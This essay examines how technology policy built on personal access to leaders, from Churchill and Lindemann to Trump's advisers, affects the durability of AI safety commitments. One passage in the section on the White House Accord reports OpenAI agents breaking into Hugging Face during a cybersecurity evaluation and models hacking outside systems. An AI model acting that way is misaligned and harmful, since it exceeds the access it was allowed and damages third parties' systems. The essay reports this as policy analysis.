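# Technology policy that rests on personal ties to powerful people, and what makes AI safety commitments last

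## How personal trust becomes technology policy

Some technology policy exists because a head of government trusts one person. A leader who cannot judge a technical question alone accepts a friend's or adviser's answer and makes it policy. Such decisions can be quick, and some are good, but they can also collapse for reasons unrelated to their merits, such as a death, a lost election or a quarrel. Many of the promises that governments and companies have made about artificial intelligence (AI) safety, such as testing powerful models before release, are fragile in the same way because they depend on the continued goodwill of whoever made them.

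Britain's bombing of German cities in the Second World War is an older case. In *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, the historian Lisa Jardine (2012) credits the physicist F. A. Lindemann, later Lord Cherwell, with persuading Winston Churchill to adopt the strategy over the objections of other government scientists, such as Henry Tizard. Both sides had calculations, but Lindemann had also been Churchill's friend since the 1920s.

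Churchill was the leader in this case: the head of government, who can decide policy. In other countries the leader may be a president, a monarch or a party chief. Churchill was also Lindemann's patron, a powerful person whose favour a policy depends on. A patron can also be a minister or relative who has the leader's attention. Lindemann was the confidant, someone who influences the leader through personal trust, whatever office they hold. He held no office when Churchill became prime minister in 1940.

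An institution is a rule or body that keeps working when new people replace the old ones, as a central bank does when its governor retires. *Court Politics*, a chapter on the staffs of American presidents, contrasts a leader's personal circle with the sociologist Max Weber's picture of bureaucracy, in which people advance through merit, formal achievement and a standard career path. The circle's main job is to carry out the leader's purposes, and that job ends when he leaves.

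A body can have a name, members and minutes without being an institution. The British government set up an AI Council of outside experts in 2019. According to the Institute for Government, a London think tank, the council stopped meeting in 2023, when the department responsible moved to more ad hoc expert advice. No law required the council, so the government could end it without repealing one.

Durability is how long a policy stays in force and in use after the people who made it have gone. A rule that officials ignore is still in force but not in use. A commitment is a promise about future conduct, and it is credible to the extent that breaking it is difficult or damaging to whoever made it. A leader's confidant may be able to get a promise in an afternoon, but making it credible is a separate task that usually takes longer.

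### Why leaders rely on one adviser for technical questions

The best-known account of the problem is C. P. Snow's *Godkin Lecture Series at Harvard University; Lecture #1* (1960). Snow was a novelist who had trained as a scientist and had selected scientific staff for British war research. He found it bizarre that in advanced industrial societies a handful of people make the "cardinal choices" in secret, without understanding what those choices depend on or what will follow from them. By cardinal choices he meant those that settle whether people live or die. Jardine lists his examples, which include the decisions to build the atomic bomb, to use it, and to go on to the hydrogen bomb. He thought the same happened in less dramatic fields such as public health.

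Leaders rely on personal trust partly because they cannot check technical claims. Most have argued about taxes throughout their careers and can tell when a finance minister is bluffing, but few can judge an estimate of bomb damage or of what an AI model might help a terrorist do. Jardine points out that Churchill did not know enough mathematics to assess Lindemann's figures. A leader in that position judges the adviser instead of the advice, and goes by loyalty, confidence and past service. In *Scientist-Overlord*, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin (1962) saw the tragedy of the affair more in Churchill's poor judgement of Lindemann's advice than in Lindemann's poor science.

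Secrecy makes this worse because it shuts out most of the people who could catch a mistake. Urgency also makes it worse, because people have to decide before the evidence is in. When Tizard's air defence committee considered radar in 1935, Snow said, nobody could run a decisive experiment for several months or perhaps a year, and Britain had no other defence against bombers. The committee also had few qualified people to turn to for advice. Tizard relied heavily on two scientists with military experience, A. V. Hill and Patrick Blackett, neither of whom the British establishment found quite acceptable. When the pool is that small, one well-placed person can end up as the only scientist present when decisions are made. Snow later wrote, in a passage that Jardine quotes, that such a position "is dangerous whoever he is".

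AI has these features in a milder form. Developers know more than anyone else about their unreleased models, and governments classify some of what they learn from national-security tests. But there is far more public expertise on AI than there was on radar in 1935.

Snow went further and argued that Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union made their cardinal choices in much the same way, whatever their constitutions prescribed. His evidence does not support so broad a claim. He told one story, mostly about wartime Britain, and called it a parable. He also acknowledged that he had been Tizard's friend and had worked from papers that Tizard's family gave him. In peacetime a legislature can refuse money and a court can strike down a rule, but neither check played much part in his story. His vocabulary is still useful, even to readers who doubt his conclusion.

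### Committees, hierarchies and courts

Snow distinguished open politics, in which politicians must answer to a parliament, an electorate or public opinion, from closed politics, in which nobody can appeal to a wider group. Sandford Borins, who teaches public management, describes closed politics as politicians and officials consulting in confidence, then presenting the public with a decision already made. In *Science and Government* (1961), the book of his Harvard lectures, Snow divided closed politics into three forms.

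In committee politics, members speak for themselves and have equal votes. They win by argument, by force of personality and by counting votes beforehand. Hierarchical politics takes place within a chain of command, such as a ministry, an armed service or a large company. Orders come from the top, but Snow thought they mattered less than outsiders believed, since anyone who wants something done has to win over people at several levels, many of whom can delay it.

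C. P. Snow defined court politics as "attempts to exert power through a man who possesses a concentration of power". He called the tie between Churchill and Lindemann the purest example possible, in a passage that The Washington Times (2013) quotes in its review of his book *Science and Government*. Lindemann's career shows how much an adviser's power can depend on such a tie. On Tizard's committee in the 1930s he was one voice among several, and The Spectator's *Salesmen in Power* (1961) records that his colleagues outnumbered and overruled him on radar. After Churchill became prime minister in 1940, Lindemann no longer needed their votes. Tizard, then the most senior scientific adviser employed by the government, resigned within three weeks of the conversation in which he realized he had lost his authority.

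Much of a confidant's power comes from how other people behave. Churchill sent away people who complained about Lindemann, and officials concluded that questioning the friend meant questioning the prime minister. Snow remembered a normally tough and intelligent man saying that "the P.M. and Prof." (Lindemann) had decided and that it was not for the likes of him to refuse. Once people lower down think like this, they give way in advance, and the confidant hardly needs to ask the leader for anything.

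Political scientists still use the idea of court politics. *How the court politics of Covid-19 help us make sense of crisis*, by Boswell, Corbett and colleagues, uses it to explain how European governing elites took advice and made decisions in the pandemic. Courts are hard to study because they leave few minutes, so most of what is known about them comes from participants, some of whom hold grudges. A University of Southampton project on Britain's recent Conservative governments argues that insider accounts, which scholars normally judge unreliable, can be usefully reanalysed as data. That seems right, though insiders can report who was in the room more reliably than whose words changed the outcome.

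### Three kinds of policy change

Policies should sometimes change, so the number of reversals matters less than why and how each one happened.

Policy volatility is repeated change that follows shifts in who holds power or favour rather than new evidence. Influence over British defence science followed Churchill's career rather than discoveries about radar or bombing. Lindemann displaced Tizard in 1940, when Churchill replaced Neville Chamberlain, a fellow Conservative, without an election. Tizard regained influence while Churchill was out of office after 1945, and Lindemann returned to government with Churchill in 1951.

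Adaptation is change by a known procedure in response to new evidence. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, expert panels report at regular intervals and the member states can then tighten the limits. They did so in 1990, after scientists found that the original cuts were too weak.

Policy changes that follow an ordinary change of governing party are a different case. In 2022, Britain's Conservative government created a Levelling Up Advisory Committee to advise on regional inequality, and the committee ended under the Labour government elected in 2024. Such a change need not rest on new evidence, but it has the voters' authority and comes on a public timetable.

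These distinctions are harder to draw in real cases. Two of the three turns in the Lindemann story also followed general elections, and a leader who drops a policy to please a friend can usually cite some new fact. The distinctions matter most when choosing remedies, because a mechanism that blocked every change of policy would prevent volatility but would also keep governments from learning and voters from getting what they voted for.

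### How personal backing ends

Someone who relies on a patron for access can lose it when the patron dies. In March 1945 Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt to introduce the physicist Leo Szilard. Jardine recounts that Szilard feared officials saw the atomic bomb as merely a bigger bomb. Roosevelt died on 12 April, before Szilard could see him, and Szilard had to start again with the staff of Harry Truman, whom he did not know.

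Loss of office has the same effect, with more warning. Lindemann's wartime ministerial post ended in July 1945, when Churchill lost the general election. Supporters can use the months before an election to make a policy more secure.

Some personal ties are very strong, but a quarrel can end others without warning. Churchill's other associates disliked Lindemann and tried to get rid of him, but by Snow's account Churchill never gave in. Lindemann's own friendship with Tizard, however, had lasted more than 25 years when it broke within half an hour at a committee meeting in 1935. People who rely on a friendship between two others have little way of knowing whether it will last.

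The leader may also still be fond of the confidant but side with a rival. *Court Politics* notes that an organisation can contain more than one court, and a leader who hears from several may act on the advice they heard last. Or the leader may change their mind without any rival or quarrel. A committee has to meet and vote to reverse a policy, but a leader who never had to give reasons for adopting one can drop it without explanation.

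### Who can undo a commitment

These events do the most damage when the leader could make the commitment alone. Governments and companies can give a promise several legal forms, and the simplest way to compare them is by who must agree to undo them. In political science, a veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy. The table makes this comparison for the United States.

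| Instrument | What it is | Who must agree to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | A public promise, usually with no legal duty to keep it | Only whoever made it |
| Executive order | A president's directive to federal agencies | The president of the day, alone |
| Statute | A law passed by Congress | The House, the Senate and the president, or two-thirds of both houses against a veto |
| Treaty | A binding agreement between states | In practice, usually the president alone, after any notice the treaty requires |

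Someone who breaks a pledge risks only their reputation. An executive order binds federal agencies, but the president who signed it can revoke it at any time, and a successor can do so on the first day in office. Regulations issued under an order take longer to remove, because an agency must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and give its reasons.

Repealing a statute is much harder. It requires formal votes in Congress, and the Senate's rules have long allowed 41 of its 100 members to block most bills. The difficulty depends on the constitution, though. A British prime minister with a solid majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal an act of Parliament, so statutes give weaker protection in Britain than in the United States.

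A treaty is the hardest of the four to create, because ratification needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but a president can sometimes withdraw from one alone. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that limited missile defences. The withdrawal took effect six months later without a Senate vote. Congress can prohibit a president from withdrawing alone by statute, as it did in 2023 for the North Atlantic Treaty, the basis of the NATO alliance. Other countries may also retaliate, so withdrawal can harm the country that leaves even where one person has the power to decide it.

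The test covers only formal repeal, and a leader who cannot repeal a law may still deny it money or staff. But it shows the main weakness of court politics as a way to get lasting policy. A confidant can directly obtain only what a leader can grant alone, which in the American system mostly means pledges and executive orders, and the leader can take those back without anyone else's agreement.

### Four views of what to do

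Snow's remedy was a more open politics. In his last Harvard lecture, broadcast on radio as *The Lesson for today* (Snow, 1961), he argued that the public should not be left at the mercy of secret committees, and he later wrote that governments must never again tolerate a "scientific overlord". Toulmin doubted that any rule could achieve this. He argued that nobody can stop a prime minister from having a friend or force a prime minister to accept a committee's advice. He also thought leaders should sometimes consult a trusted individual, because collective advice has its own risks.

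People who want AI safety commitments to last face the same disagreement, and they give four main answers:

- Work through the people the leader trusts, because that is where the decisions get made and no other route is as fast.
- Write the commitments into statutes and give them to standing bodies, so that no single person can undo them.
- Build organised support among voters, companies, professions and campaign groups, so that a leader who drops a commitment pays a political price.
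- Keep policy easy to change, because knowledge about AI is moving so quickly that a rule made to last may preserve a mistake.

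## How access to the president shaped American AI safety policy, 2023 to 2026

American AI policy changed direction several times between 2023 and 2026, and newspapers attributed more than one of those changes to phone calls. President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's order on testing powerful models and later signed his own. In September 2026, six companies signed a safety pledge at the White House with Trump present.

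Anyone can check what a president signed, when he signed it and what he told reporters. The motives are less certain, because accounts of private calls mostly come from officials who withheld their names, and many of them had taken sides in the dispute they were describing.

### Biden's order and its revocation

President Joe Biden signed his main AI order, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Its central safety provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over private industry for national defence. The provision applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, more than any model then on the market had used. Companies that trained such models had to tell the government about the training run, how they protected the finished model against theft, and the results of their red-team tests, in which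 people try to make a model do dangerous things.

Biden also had trusted advisers on AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, directed much of the White House's AI work, and the heads of leading AI companies visited in May 2023. But Biden's executive order was more than one adviser's project. It filled 36 pages of the Federal Register and assigned work to many agencies.

The order's weakness was its legal form, since a later president could revoke it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports a standing requirement, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden had signed it. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal, so the change of governing party is enough to explain it, without a confidant's influence.

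Trump's administration kept one part of Biden's policy, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Several companies still voluntarily share their most advanced models with it, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

### David Sacks and the order against state laws

Trump named David Sacks his "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024. Sacks was a venture capitalist and a host of the podcast *All-In*, and he had held a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco that June. The post did not require Senate confirmation. In *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to Sacks, stresses his large investments in AI and cryptocurrency and accuses him of steering policy to the industry's benefit. Kahn describes him as a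 man of conviction, an "accelerationist" who thinks federal regulation would slow American companies in a race with China. Both descriptions can be true, but Trump had promised to deregulate AI before he appointed Sacks, so neither establishes how much of Trump's policy came from Sacks.

State AI laws became one of the main fights of Sacks's time in the post. The administration wanted preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law on the same subject, but Congress would not pass it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump signed an executive order instead in December 2025.

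A president cannot cancel a state law by decree, so the December order worked indirectly. It directed the attorney general to form a team to sue states over their AI laws, directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. States continued to legislate. Sacks's side had obtained what a president could give alone, but the most important power, to override state laws by statute, remained with Congress.

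Sacks left the post in late March 2026 and joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an outside advisory panel. He kept his influence as a confidant of Trump, but no longer held an office that required him to explain himself. He sat in on official briefings in May, and in September CBS News still described him as Trump's top adviser on AI in the headline of *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

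### The alarm over Mythos

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company decided against a general release because hackers could have used the model against banks or power grids. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected technology and financial companies so that they could repair their systems first. According to *AI #170*, an issue of the blogger thezvi's weekly digest of AI news and commentary, the project had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by late May.

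Mythos changed the argument inside the administration. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried about the financial system, and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, listened to him and helped reopen contact with Anthropic. Wiles had not usually handled AI day to day. When she left in November, The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* called her the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months.

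The new model, Mythos, probably mattered more than the change of confidants from Sacks to Wiles. The timing cannot show which mattered more, because Sacks left his post and Mythos appeared within a few weeks of each other. But an article on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' analysis, calls the testing order that followed a "notable departure" for this administration and names the arrival of more capable models as the catalyst. Bessent had something to warn about because of Mythos, and his access to Wiles got the warning heard quickly.

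For some weeks the government controlled Mythos without any written rule. Kahn cites press reports that the White House blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access, on national security grounds. OpenAI had built GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, but the government watched its distribution far less closely. Neither company could point to a standard that explained the difference.

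### The testing order of May and June

The administration then tried to put a rule in writing. Under the order that Trump planned to sign on 21 May 2026, AI companies could voluntarily give their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing, up to 90 days before release.

Officials from several departments had spent weeks on the wording, and they had disagreed about a good deal. The Commerce Department wanted to keep the lead on testing through CAISI, while the intelligence agencies wanted it for themselves. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested in public that AI models might need approval as new drugs do, and Wiles rebuked him on social media. Politico's reporters, whom thezvi quotes, counted three camps:

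- Sacks wanted little or no regulation.
- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his colleague Emil Michael wanted more barriers for models like Mythos.
- Wiles and Bessent stood between them and favoured a voluntary first look for the government.

The leading companies had seen the plan too, and at least Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support.

Sacks attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly gave the impression that he would not oppose it. Trump called off the signing on the morning it was due to take place, when company executives were already travelling to Washington. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China.

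Those events were public, but the explanation for them rests on anonymous sources. A senior White House official told Politico that Sacks had called Trump that morning without warning anyone, including his own staff. According to Politico, Sacks argued that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. According to press accounts, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also pressed Trump directly. Both men denied it, and Musk added that he did not know what was in the order. Another theory, relayed by thezvi, is that too few executives could reach Washington in time for the photographs.

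The account of the Sacks call is the best supported of these. Several outlets reported the call, and Trump's stated reason matches the argument that Sacks reportedly made. But Trump had long said much the same about China, and the officials who briefed against Sacks did so just after he had wrecked weeks of their work. The claims about Musk and Zuckerberg are weaker because they come from anonymous sources and were denied on the record.

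Trump signed a version of the order twelve days later, on 2 June. It is less clear who persuaded him to sign than who had stopped him. The best evidence is in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), which reports that Bessent and Wiles worked behind the scenes to encourage some oversight, including voluntary reviews of models. However, it describes months of general effort and does not show that either of them changed Trump's mind in those twelve days. More than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had also published a letter in the week of the cancelled ceremony asking him to test and approve powerful models before release.

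#### What the signed version contains

The published text, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the agencies 60 days to build the system, which works as follows:

1. Agencies create classified tests of how well AI models can attack or defend computer systems, and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass it and count as "covered frontier models".
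2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building will count.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen important systems against attack.

The obvious change from the May text was the review period, which fell from 90 days to 30. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the 30 days end when the first outside partners receive the model, which may be some time before its public release. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, treats the June text as a narrower version of the May one.

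A draft that The Washington Post quoted in May already ruled out compulsory licensing in almost the same words as the final clause, so the clause was probably not a concession to Sacks. If so, his intervention won a delay of less than two weeks and a shorter review. The 60 days are useful to companies that release new models every few months, but they are much less than he had reportedly asked for.

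The order was a real but narrow gain for supporters of testing. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models, the most capable of their time, before release. But the threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not meet it unless the model was also skilled at hacking. Companies can also legally decline to take part.

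Outsiders also could not read the framework the agencies had built. On 9 September, more than a month after the 60 days had run out, a group of advocates wrote to Trump asking him to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). An unpublished framework is easy to weaken because outsiders cannot identify what has been removed.

### Anthropic's quarrels with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department

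Anthropic's dealings with the administration in the same months show how much could depend on which official a company faced. Early in 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow "any lawful use" of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit.

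By late May another part of the government was close to a contract with Anthropic. Officials told reporters, in an account that thezvi quotes, that American spy agencies would use the company's tools under terms that left out the phrase "any lawful use" and kept Mythos away from Americans' data. The White House wanted the contract to be a model for other companies. The Pentagon, meanwhile, kept its designation of the company in place.

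The next dispute began in June, within about two weeks of the testing order, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that placed its models under export controls. Anthropic took its Mythos and Fable models offline. Axios judged that Lutnick had in effect created a licensing regime that could extend to other developers.

This was hard to square with the order of 2 June, which has a clause against licensing. But that clause covers only the part of the order that sets up voluntary testing, and it did not limit the Commerce Secretary's existing powers under export law. Companies had relied on the administration's dislike of licensing, but that dislike did not bind the next official who had a reason to act.

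Both a safety concern and a power struggle lay behind the letter. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had raised concerns with Bessent about the safety of Anthropic's models. The affair also improved Lutnick's standing at the White House. According to unnamed sources, he had been out of favour for straying from the agreed message in television interviews. After the letter, a senior official praised him for fixing a problem instead of being one, and he stood beside Trump at the G7 summit press conference. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, complained that Bessent's Treasury was too involved in AI, while Bessent's allies thought Cairncross was too slow.

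Talks soon replaced confrontation. Lutnick discussed wider access to advanced models on the sidelines of the summit, and Chris Fall of CAISI held technical meetings in Washington. By October, Curi reports, the Commerce Department was managing the voluntary reviews and had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The order had put the Treasury, the NSA and the Homeland Security Department in charge and given Commerce only a consulting role, so Lutnick's department had regained the influence it seemed to have lost in the spring. By December the public could use Anthropic's Fable line again.

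Chip exports had already shown how much influence a company head with access to the president could have. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which stopped the sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in July, and within days the company announced that the government would grant the licences. In August Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% of the revenue and that Huang had bargained him down to 15%. In December he allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25%. Because Trump described the bargaining himself, the chip case is better evidence of influence than any account of the calls of May 2026. Huang's access does not fully explain the decisions, however, because Sacks had argued that China should go on depending on American chips, and in the summer of 2025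 American negotiators needed China to resume its exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics.

### The White House Accord

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation the following month. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

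Trump first responded by playing down the danger. In mid-September he called the fear that a superintelligence could threaten human existence a hoax and refused to allow any slowdown, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. Sacks told the same network that the worry was "becoming a panic". In *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, Basu (2026) found the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley "remarkably durable".

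Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which by then belonged to Musk's SpaceX. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the Accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

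People who disagreed about almost everything else could accept the text. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start". Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as if the matter were closed. The text's mention of future "laws or regulations" is vague enough to suit both men.

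AI safety failures explain why the White House wanted an agreement in September better than access to the president does. Basu presents the Accord as Washington's response to the worst run of such failures so far, and it is hard to imagine Trump asking for outside auditors two weeks after the hoax remark if they had not happened. The failures do not explain why Washington chose a voluntary pledge when Congress could have passed a law, but that choice fits the preferences of Trump and the people around him. At the launch, Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

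#### Clayton's task force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as its heads. Curi also lists Scott Kupor, a former Silicon Valley investor who runs the federal government's personnel office, as a co-chair. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group adopted a charter in mid-October. The group has 120 days to do its work, which takes it into February 2027.

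The task force has a charter and a deadline, which make it more orderly than the improvised efforts of the spring, but it still has to reconcile the same people. According to Curi, Bessent and Wiles favor some oversight, while Sacks and Emil Michael oppose anything that might slow development. Yet in May, Politico reported that Michael was among those who wanted more barriers. Either he changed his mind over the summer or he wanted barriers around Anthropic's models in particular. The discrepancy is a reason not to treat these camps as fixed.

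Kupor argues that voluntary promises might still bind companies. He and other officials believe that outside audits and direct reports to company boards make securities law apply, with consequences as serious as those of ordinary regulation. A company that falsely tells investors it has met a safety standard may indeed face a fraud claim. But securities law punishes false statements, so a company can set itself a weak standard and describe it honestly without breaking that law.

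The task force had been working for a month when Wiles left. On 6 November, the White House's *President Trump Names Stephen Miller as 33rd White House Chief of Staff* (2026) announced that her deputy, Stephen Miller, known mainly for his hard line on immigration, would succeed her. Company heads lost a sympathetic official. They had relied on Wiles and Sacks to talk Trump out of his aides' most aggressive immigration plans, according to a report by the news site Semafor quoted in Political Wire's *Stephen Miller Shuts Door On Big Business* (2026). Two weeks later, Raw Story's *Stephen Miller 'cleaning house' while Trump shames his latest casualty* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Miller was going after officials loyal to Wiles.

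The June testing order requires the agencies to consult the White House chief of staff, through the national cyber director, as they design the system. When Trump signed it, the chief of staff was Wiles, who wanted the reviews. Miller now holds that post and the consulting role that comes with it, although the order has not been amended. Supporters of oversight have therefore lost both a friendly contact and an ally with a formal say in the system's design.

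The Accord nevertheless kept moving. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and set the first dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It also announces a process for making sure that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
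- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum standards for its internal controls.
- By the same day, each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review whether it is keeping to the Accord.

Every company that signed in September was still taking part in December. These dates are also more specific than anything in the original page, and the public can check some of them. However, the companies choose and pay their own auditors, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the arrangement as a "nonbinding accord". The Accord has so far lasted four weeks since Wiles left, but that is a mild test because Clayton, who was running the task force, kept his job.

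### How long the decisions lasted

The table compares the main decisions. Its third column includes both public facts and anonymous reports, and a name there means only that the president, or the official who made the decision, reportedly listened to that person.

| Decision | Instrument | Who reportedly had access | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must report on very large models (October 2023) | Executive order | Reed; company heads | Under 15 months, until Trump revoked it |
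| Nvidia needs a licence to sell H20 chips to China (April 2025) | Export licensing | Huang; Sacks | About three months |
| Federal action against state AI laws (December 2025) | Executive order | Sacks | Still in use in June 2026, in the Colorado case |
| Voluntary testing, up to 90 days (May 2026) | Draft executive order | Sacks; Musk and Zuckerberg, who deny it | Trump never signed it |
| Voluntary testing, up to 30 days (June 2026) | Executive order | Wiles; Bessent | Reviews still running in October 2026 |
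| Pentagon label on Anthropic (early 2026) | Supply chain designation | Hegseth | Still in place in late May 2026, while spy agencies negotiated a contract |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models (June 2026) | Letter from the Commerce Secretary | Lutnick; Amazon, through Bessent | The Fable line was back in public use by December 2026 |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Voluntary pledge | The six companies; Sacks | In effect, with first deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

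None of these decisions needed a vote in Congress, and neither side of the safety debate consistently benefited from that. People who wanted testing lost Biden's reporting requirement, then won a weaker system from an administration that took office promising to deregulate. Sacks stopped a signing ceremony on the day it was due to happen, but Trump signed most of the same order within two weeks, and Lutnick imposed something close to the licensing that Sacks had warned about. Some government offices trusted Anthropic more than any other source on Mythos, while others considered it a security risk.

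Politico reported that Sacks had told Trump a later president could make voluntary testing mandatory. Supporters of testing worry that a later president could abolish it. Because a president can change an executive order without Congress, both sides have a reason, in principle, to want the terms set in a statute, though they would write very different terms.

The safety decisions of 2026 followed a fairly consistent order. First, new dangers (Mythos in April and the hacking incidents in the summer) pushed the White House towards some kind of oversight that it had earlier resisted. People with access to the president then seem to have affected the details, such as the date of a signature, the length of a review or the choice of a pledge over a law. Those details matter a great deal to a company with a model to release. The July 2025 reversal on chips is an exception, because no comparable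 discovery came before it. Huang's meetings with Trump, together with the trade talks, have to explain much more of that decision.

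## The case for working through people the leader trusts

A few phone calls reportedly stopped the signing of the testing order in May 2026, so the order's supporters could reasonably conclude that they too needed someone who could call the leader.

The first argument for working through people the leader trusts is speed. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the next three years are likely to be the turning point for AI, and that stable policy will have to come from Congress while the president is open to "policy by phone call". Someone who accepts their timetable could draw the opposite conclusion, because Congress can spend more than three years on a single bill, while a president can sign an order within days of hearing a good argument.

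The argument also rests on competition for the leader's attention. A president who hears nothing from advocates of AI safety will still take calls about AI from people who want something else. If advocates refuse on principle to seek access, the president will keep relying on personal contacts, and the advocates' opponents will face less competition.

Toulmin's 1962 reply to Snow supports the same approach. Toulmin argued that Lindemann's power came from his personal influence with Churchill and not from any constitutional rule, so there was no position to abolish. Similarly, the head of the army cannot stop a prime minister from appointing a personal military adviser, and can only press the general staff's collective recommendations harder. He thought Snow had a strong case for a scientific equivalent of the general staff, but not for making a prime minister accept advice that "offends his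 political 'nose'".

Toulmin was right that rules cannot stop a leader from having confidants. But rules can limit what a confidant can obtain, as Sacks found when Trump could not cancel state AI laws by decree. Toulmin's remedy was to educate politicians to judge advisers better, which would take longer than passing most bills.

### What access gave Vannevar Bush

The best historical case for working through confidants is the American engineer Vannevar Bush. In the First World War he developed a magnetic device for detecting submarines, but poor coordination kept it from effective use. According to Wiesner's *Vannevar Bush* (1979), the experience convinced him that soldiers and civilian inventors had no proper way of working together. By 1939 he was president of the Carnegie Institution, a private research organisation in Washington. He and the heads of Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute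 of Technology (MIT) and Bell Telephone Laboratories feared that the United States was unprepared for the new war in Europe.

Bush was not a friend of Roosevelt's and admired Herbert Hoover, the Republican whom Roosevelt had beaten in 1932. He reached the president through other people. According to Xconomy's *Milestones of Innovation 8* (2015), Bush approached Roosevelt's uncle, Frederic Delano, a Carnegie trustee, and then met Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser, who liked both Bush and his plan. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that Bush had also cleared the plan with the armed forces and the government's science agencies before he saw the president, which left fewer people to object afterwards.

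Hopkins took Bush in to see Roosevelt on 12 June 1940, two days before German troops entered Paris. Bush brought a one-page proposal for a National Defense Research Committee, run by scientists and with its own money, which would pay universities and companies to develop weapons. He expected hard questions and a longer meeting, but after about ten minutes Roosevelt told him to write "OK, FDR" on the page.

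The formal order followed on 27 June. According to *National Defense Research Committee*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, the administration needed no new law because it briefly revived a dormant First World War council of six cabinet secretaries for legal authority. Wiesner calculates that the scientists gained nearly a year and a half of work before the United States entered the war.

Xconomy credits Bush's organisation with the radar that drove German submarines away from the Atlantic convoys, the proximity fuse (which sets off a shell near its target), the mass production of penicillin and the atomic bomb. This gives it too much credit, since British scientists had started much of this work. Henry Tizard, who had lost his authority in London that summer, led the mission that brought Britain's best radar component to Washington in September 1940. But Bush's committee already existed when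 he arrived and could use the component immediately.

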